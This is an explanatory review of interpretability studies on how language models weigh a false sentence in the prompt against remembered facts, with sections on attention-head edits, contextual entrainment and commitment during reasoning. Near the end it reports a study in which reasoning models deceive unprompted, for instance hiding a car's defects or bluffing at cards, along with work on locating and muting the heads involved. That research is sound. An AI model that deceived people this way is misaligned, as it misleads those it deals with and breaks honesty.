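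The edit does not seem to strengthen recall. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that strengthening these heads can also suppress the right word when the sentence in the prompt is true. Editing random heads did not reproduce the effect. With large multipliers, GPT-2 small increasingly produced neither word, as it would if the heads were blocking one answer without supplying another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Li and colleagues that heads favouring the context and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the conflict between context and memory changes slightly, so the labels may not be stable either.

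The edit was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Switching off the head that most favoured the false word raised the share of true answers only from 15 to about 22 per cent, and so did separately boosting the two heads that most favoured the true word. The projections had shown one strong head for the false word and a diffuse set for the true one, so the choice between the two words may depend on more heads than were edited, or the projections may have missed the important ones.

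### Removing the false sentence

Rewinding this prompt means deleting "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google." and running the model on "iPhone was developed by". If the model has learned the fact, "Apple" should be the top-ranked next token.

Ortu and colleagues meant to include only prompts that pass this test. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true word came first on 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts but on only 5,179 of the GPT-2 ones. On the others, the true word would have failed to come first even without a false sentence, so its failure with one is weak evidence that the model favoured the text over its memory. The main result held after the correction. On 6,098 properly filtered prompts, GPT-2 small chose the true word 5 per cent of the time before the attention edit and 46 per cent after it.

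Comparing ranks layer by layer shows where the two runs diverge. The figures in this table are illustrative, not taken from any paper, and describe a 12-layer model.

| After layer | "Google", full prompt | "Apple", full prompt | "Google", sentence removed | "Apple", sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,900 | 1,400 | 2,600 | 1,500 |
| 7 | 35 | 120 | 800 | 140 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 240 | 8 |
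| 12 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 1 |

"Apple" follows almost the same path in both runs, so the false sentence has added a competitor without disturbing whatever raises "Apple" in the ranking. If "Apple" had stayed near 120th in the full prompt while reaching first place in the short one, the sentence would have interfered with recall itself. "Google" climbs to 15th even without the sentence, presumably because it is a plausible maker of phones, so the sentence does not explain all of its rise from a rank in the thousands.

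Logits show more precisely how much of the change comes from each word. Suppose that, relative to the vocabulary average, the final logit for "Google" is 15.2 in the full prompt and 9.4 in the short one, while the logit for "Apple" is 13.0 in the full prompt and 13.3 in the short one (again illustrative). The sentence moved the difference between the two words by 6.1 logits, of which 5.8 came from raising "Google" and 0.3 from lowering "Apple".

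### What else the cut changes

Deleting the sentence removes a false claim, but it also removes the word "Google", the instruction "Redefine" and an earlier copy of the phrase "iPhone was developed by". Every remaining token moves to an earlier position, where GPT-2 adds a different learned vector. Unless the software inserts a start marker, "iPhone" becomes the first token of the text, where the residual stream often behaves unusually.

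Dotsinski and colleagues kept the false sentence but replaced the repeated phrase after it with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the true word 49.8 per cent of the time, about as often as after the attention edit. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but a difference this large suggests that much of the false word's lead came from completing a repeated sentence rather than from treating the claim as a correction. When the attention edit was applied to the questions as well, the model gave the false word on only 175 of 4,329 prompts. The paper reports this as 94 per cent true, counting only the prompts that still produced one of the two words. Roughly 1,400 prompts produced neither, so the model gave the true word on about 64 per cent of all prompts.

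Even with the false sentence removed, a model can still take the answer from the prompt rather than from memory. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concern vehicles or electronics, and most of the product names begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator". A model can complete "Microsoft Office 2007 was developed by" by copying the first word. Copying may also explain why the true word scored well at the subject in early layers, since Dotsinski and colleagues found no such signal in prompts about arts and entertainment. The attention edit made the true word the more frequent answer in only three subject categories, all related to vehicles, computers or telecoms.

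Better controls change fewer things at once:

| Version | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence of equal length, such as one about baking bread | Length and positions | The claim, "Google" and the repeated phrase |
| "Redefine: Gmail was developed by Google." | "Google" and most of the repeated phrase | The false claim about the iPhone |
| The original text, with attention to "Google" blocked | All the words and positions | The routes from "Google" that the researcher blocks |
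| The original text, with activations restored from the neutral version | All the words and positions | What those activations had carried |

Equal length means an equal number of tokens, not words.

Blocking attention means zeroing the attention weights from chosen later positions to "Google". If the block covers only the last position, information can still arrive indirectly through the full stop and the second "iPhone", which may already carry information from "Google". Blocking every later position prevents this. The block can also be limited to certain layers. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) stops the tokens that name an entity from attending to a retrieved passage in every layer up to a cutoff, then varies the cutoff. Removing the weight before the softmax shifts the head's attention to other tokens, whereas removing it afterwards makes the head write less.

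Restoring activations means replacing the stream at the last position, after a chosen layer, with its value from the neutral version. If "Google" is still the top prediction after a copy at layer 6, later heads must have read it from the context again. If "Apple" is the top prediction after a copy at layer 10, the heads in the remaining layers no longer add enough from the context to change the result. Equal length is useful here because the positions in the two runs line up. A copy after the last layer would always reproduce the neutral answer, so only earlier layers are informative.

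### Words that rise because they appeared

No inserted sentence is completely neutral. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed that language models raise the score of almost any word that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Putting the single word "Promotion" before "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Entrainment doesn't require the text before the word to be repeated, as copying by induction heads does.

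The tests covered GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The tested words usually started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and appearing in the context could multiply these probabilities by 10 to 100. For words this unlikely, that is a gain of about 2.3 to 4.6 logits relative to the rest of the vocabulary. A control sentence for the iPhone prompt should therefore contain no company names, and averaging over several such sentences is safer than relying on one.

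Adding an irrelevant sentence can make a model more likely to give the right answer. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russians speaking Russian shifted its top answers to "Spanish" and related words, because the sentence showed what kind of answer was expected. Removing it would make "Spanish" less likely, even though it isn't about Argentina. The meaning of the added sentence also affected how strongly it changed the answer. For a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia".

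Niu and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible by training an on-off switch for each one. Zeroing the selected heads, 3 to 10 per cent of the total, brought the model's output close to its output without context. They found somewhat different heads for different relations, such as capitals and colours, and concluded that the heads are largely task-specific.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, reached a different conclusion in October 2026. Their prompts put a true but irrelevant fact before the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They measured the margin, which is the logit of "Beijing" minus that of "Tokyo", with and without the first sentence. The harm done by the sentence is

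$$D = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}$$

Across 19 relations, they kept the prompts where, without the extra sentence, the model preferred the right answer, and where $D$ was at least 0.5. About three quarters of the test prompts qualified, with an average $D$ of 3.86. They then zeroed 80 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads and divided the resulting gain in the margin by $D$. A score of 1 means that zeroing the heads exactly undid the harm.

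Heads chosen on a mixture of all the relations (the general set) scored 1.46 on average, and heads chosen separately for each relation scored 1.40. The general set shared about 33 heads on average with a relation's own set, compared with about 6 expected by chance, and 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one relation's set. Heads that the separate searches seldom selected scored only 0.08, and random heads scored around zero or below. A set worked best on the relation used to choose it, but most of the effect came from heads that many relations share. The general set also did less damage to answers on ordinary questions with no distracting sentence.

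Scores above 1 show that muting these heads is not equivalent to deleting the distracting sentence. If the sentence cuts the margin from 6 to 2, a score of 1.46 raises it to about 7.8, higher than it was without the sentence. The heads may have been suppressing the right answer for reasons unrelated to the distractor, or zeroing them may have disturbed later layers. Zheng and Shi also got the effect by replacing the heads' activations with those from the prompt without the distractor, so it did not depend on zeroing. A direct check is to mute the same heads on both versions of the prompt and see whether the gap between the versions closes.

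The score depends on the number of heads in a way that would be hard to predict from single-head tests. The top 20 general heads scored 0.21, the top 40 scored 0.72 and all 80 scored 1.46. The second 20 added more than twice as much as the first. Either the ranking is imperfect near the top, or the heads partly compensate for one another until enough of them are gone.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search to whole sentences and points out that Niu and colleagues located entrainment heads in only one model. Zheng and Shi repeated their main experiments on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

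### Moving the relevant passage

Rearranging the prompt also changes the context without adding or removing words. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, gave GPT-2 a question with three or five documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last, as earlier work had found in larger models.

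Kongmanee used the logit lens on a 12-layer GPT-2 to record the layer at which the right word first reached the top of the list and the layer at which it became final. The gap between these layers was widest when the document was in the middle of the input. With longer inputs, the right word reached the top at about the same layer wherever the document was, but took more layers to become final when the document was in the middle.

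Kongmanee concludes that the model needs more refinement in those cases. The gap shows only that the right word reached first place, lost it and regained it. The later layers could be processing information from the other documents, or the right word's lead could have been too small to survive minor changes in the scores. If the comparison includes only right answers, it also covers somewhat different questions at each position, because the model gets fewer right when the document is in the middle. Following the same questions through all the positions, and recording the size of the lead as well as the rank, would separate these explanations.

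### Settling in the layers and settling in the text

A settling layer is measured at one position in the text. Suppose a model is reasoning about who made a phone, and after each sentence a researcher adds "Answer:" and reads the token ranks at every layer. "Google" might settle in first place at layer 25 after the first sentence, and "Apple" might do so at the same layer after the third, so the answer can change while the settling layer stays the same. The jump that *The Hard Decision Layer* located in Qwen is likewise a jump across layers at one position, and does not show when an answer becomes fixed during a longer piece of reasoning.

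Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for that moment. They placed four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in five situations where the models could gain by deceiving someone, such as selling a car with hidden defects or bluffing at cards. Nobody told the models to deceive. A program with access to the full facts labelled each outcome as honest or deceptive.

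Their procedure rewinds a finished piece of reasoning to the end of sentence $k$, samples 50 new continuations from there and records the share that end in deception, $\hat p(k)$. To save computation, they first search for a point where this share exceeds one half, then sample more densely around the largest rise. This gives about 14 points per text. A sentence counts as a commitment point if

$$\hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1) > 0.3$$

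which is about three standard errors with 50 samples at each point. Because they cut only from the end, the problems of shifted positions and missing sentences do not arise.

Such jumps came on average 57 to 67 per cent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. The share of deceptive texts in which the search found a jump ranged from 16 per cent for GPT-OSS 20B to 58 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the rest, the chance of deception may have risen gradually, been high from the start or jumped somewhere the search missed.

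"Point of no return" is also too strong a name for what the test detects. A rise from 10 deceptive continuations in 50 to 30 in 50 would qualify, although 20 would still end honestly. In one of the five situations, a guide directs someone through a maze and any move off the shortest route counts as deception, so even an honest mistake is labelled as deception. Human readers did notice the change at the detected sentences. The majority expected deception in 26 per cent of cases when they saw the text up to the sentence before, and in 79 per cent when the detected sentence was added.

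*When Does a Language Model Commit?*, also from May 2026, measures the answer directly at every token. Its main task asks Qwen3 4B whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model fills in a fixed template, with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". At each token before the verdict, the researchers compute

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

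where each probability is that of the model writing the corresponding verdict next. The commitment time is the first token from which $\delta_t$ keeps favouring the eventual answer, provided that it starts with a margin of at least 2. That margin gives the favoured answer 88 per cent of the probability shared between the two.

They score both answers because their model always picks the most likely next token. Restarting it partway through its own text reproduces the same ending every time, so an unchanged answer would not be evidence that the model had committed to it. Merrill and Srivastava avoid this problem by sampling with some randomness.

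Across four versions of the task, commitment came an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. In a stricter repeat with tidier templates, the lead was 3.5 to 13.7 tokens. A short lead in the parity task is not very surprising, because the template makes the model write "even" or "odd" on the line above the verdict, so a reader would also know the verdict several tokens early. The longest leads came from a different task, which asks whether one sum is greater than another.

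The commitment time can be established only afterwards, because it depends on the preference not changing later. A simple rule that stopped once $\delta_t$ had a margin of 2 and had kept the same sign for three tokens picked the eventual answer 95 per cent of the time in the comparison task, but only 52 per cent of the time in the basic parity task, which is close to chance. The measure also tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. In eight of the comparison problems, the model settled on a wrong answer before writing it.

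### Readable heads and effective heads

The same study tested whether the heads that best reveal the preference also control it. For each head, the researchers fitted a linear formula that estimates $\delta$ from the head's output. For the best heads, the estimates had correlations with $\delta$ between 0.89 and 0.97 in the four versions of the task. The researchers then pushed heads' outputs in the direction that should favour a chosen answer and measured the change in $\delta$ on new examples. As a control, they did the same to random heads, using directions fitted the same way.

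| Intervention | Mean shift in δ | Median shift | Moved as intended | Favoured answer flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most readable heads, fitted direction | 0.026 | 0.026 | 60% | 0.9% |
| Random heads, fitted direction | 0.070 | 0.025 | 63% | 1.0% |
| Most readable heads, random direction | −0.020 | −0.002 | 49% | 1.0% |

The most readable heads did no better than random ones. The random heads' higher mean probably reflects a few large shifts, since the medians are almost equal. But both interventions barely worked, as every effect in the table is tiny compared with the margin of 2 that counts as commitment. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that a few readable heads control the answer, but it doesn't show that these heads are unimportant either. Pushing the whole stream at layer 24 did only slightly better. At the greatest strength tried, it shifted $\delta$ by 0.115 on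 average, against a typical margin of about 2.6, and changed no final answers in a small test.

A preference can be readable from a head that doesn't control anything if the head receives a copy of it from elsewhere. If many heads have copies, changing one leaves the others in place. The correlations also came from fitted formulas, so the result doesn't directly test heads ranked by their vocabulary projections. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) does select heads by projection, using prompts whose worked examples disagree, and then mutes them to check that they affect the answer.

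Merrill and Srivastava selected heads by their estimated effect instead. At each commitment point, they took the deceptive sentence and an honest alternative that followed the same text. For each head, they estimated how much patching in its activations from the honest sentence would lower the deceptive sentence's probability. They then chose the smallest group of heads that at least halved this probability in the card game when patched. The groups contained between 0.8 and 8.3 per cent of the model's heads. In the other four situations, patching these heads lowered the deceptive sentence's probability per token by 31 to 77 per cent, while patching random heads usually lowered it by less than 15 per cent.

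That is a clear advantage over random heads, but the outcome is narrower, because a model that is less likely to write one deceptive sentence may write another. When Merrill and Srivastava pushed the selected heads of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model towards honesty for 50 tokens and then let it continue freely, the deception rate fell only from 63 to 52 per cent. The two studies also differ in tasks, models and the number of heads and tokens changed, so their different results cannot be attributed only to how they chose heads.
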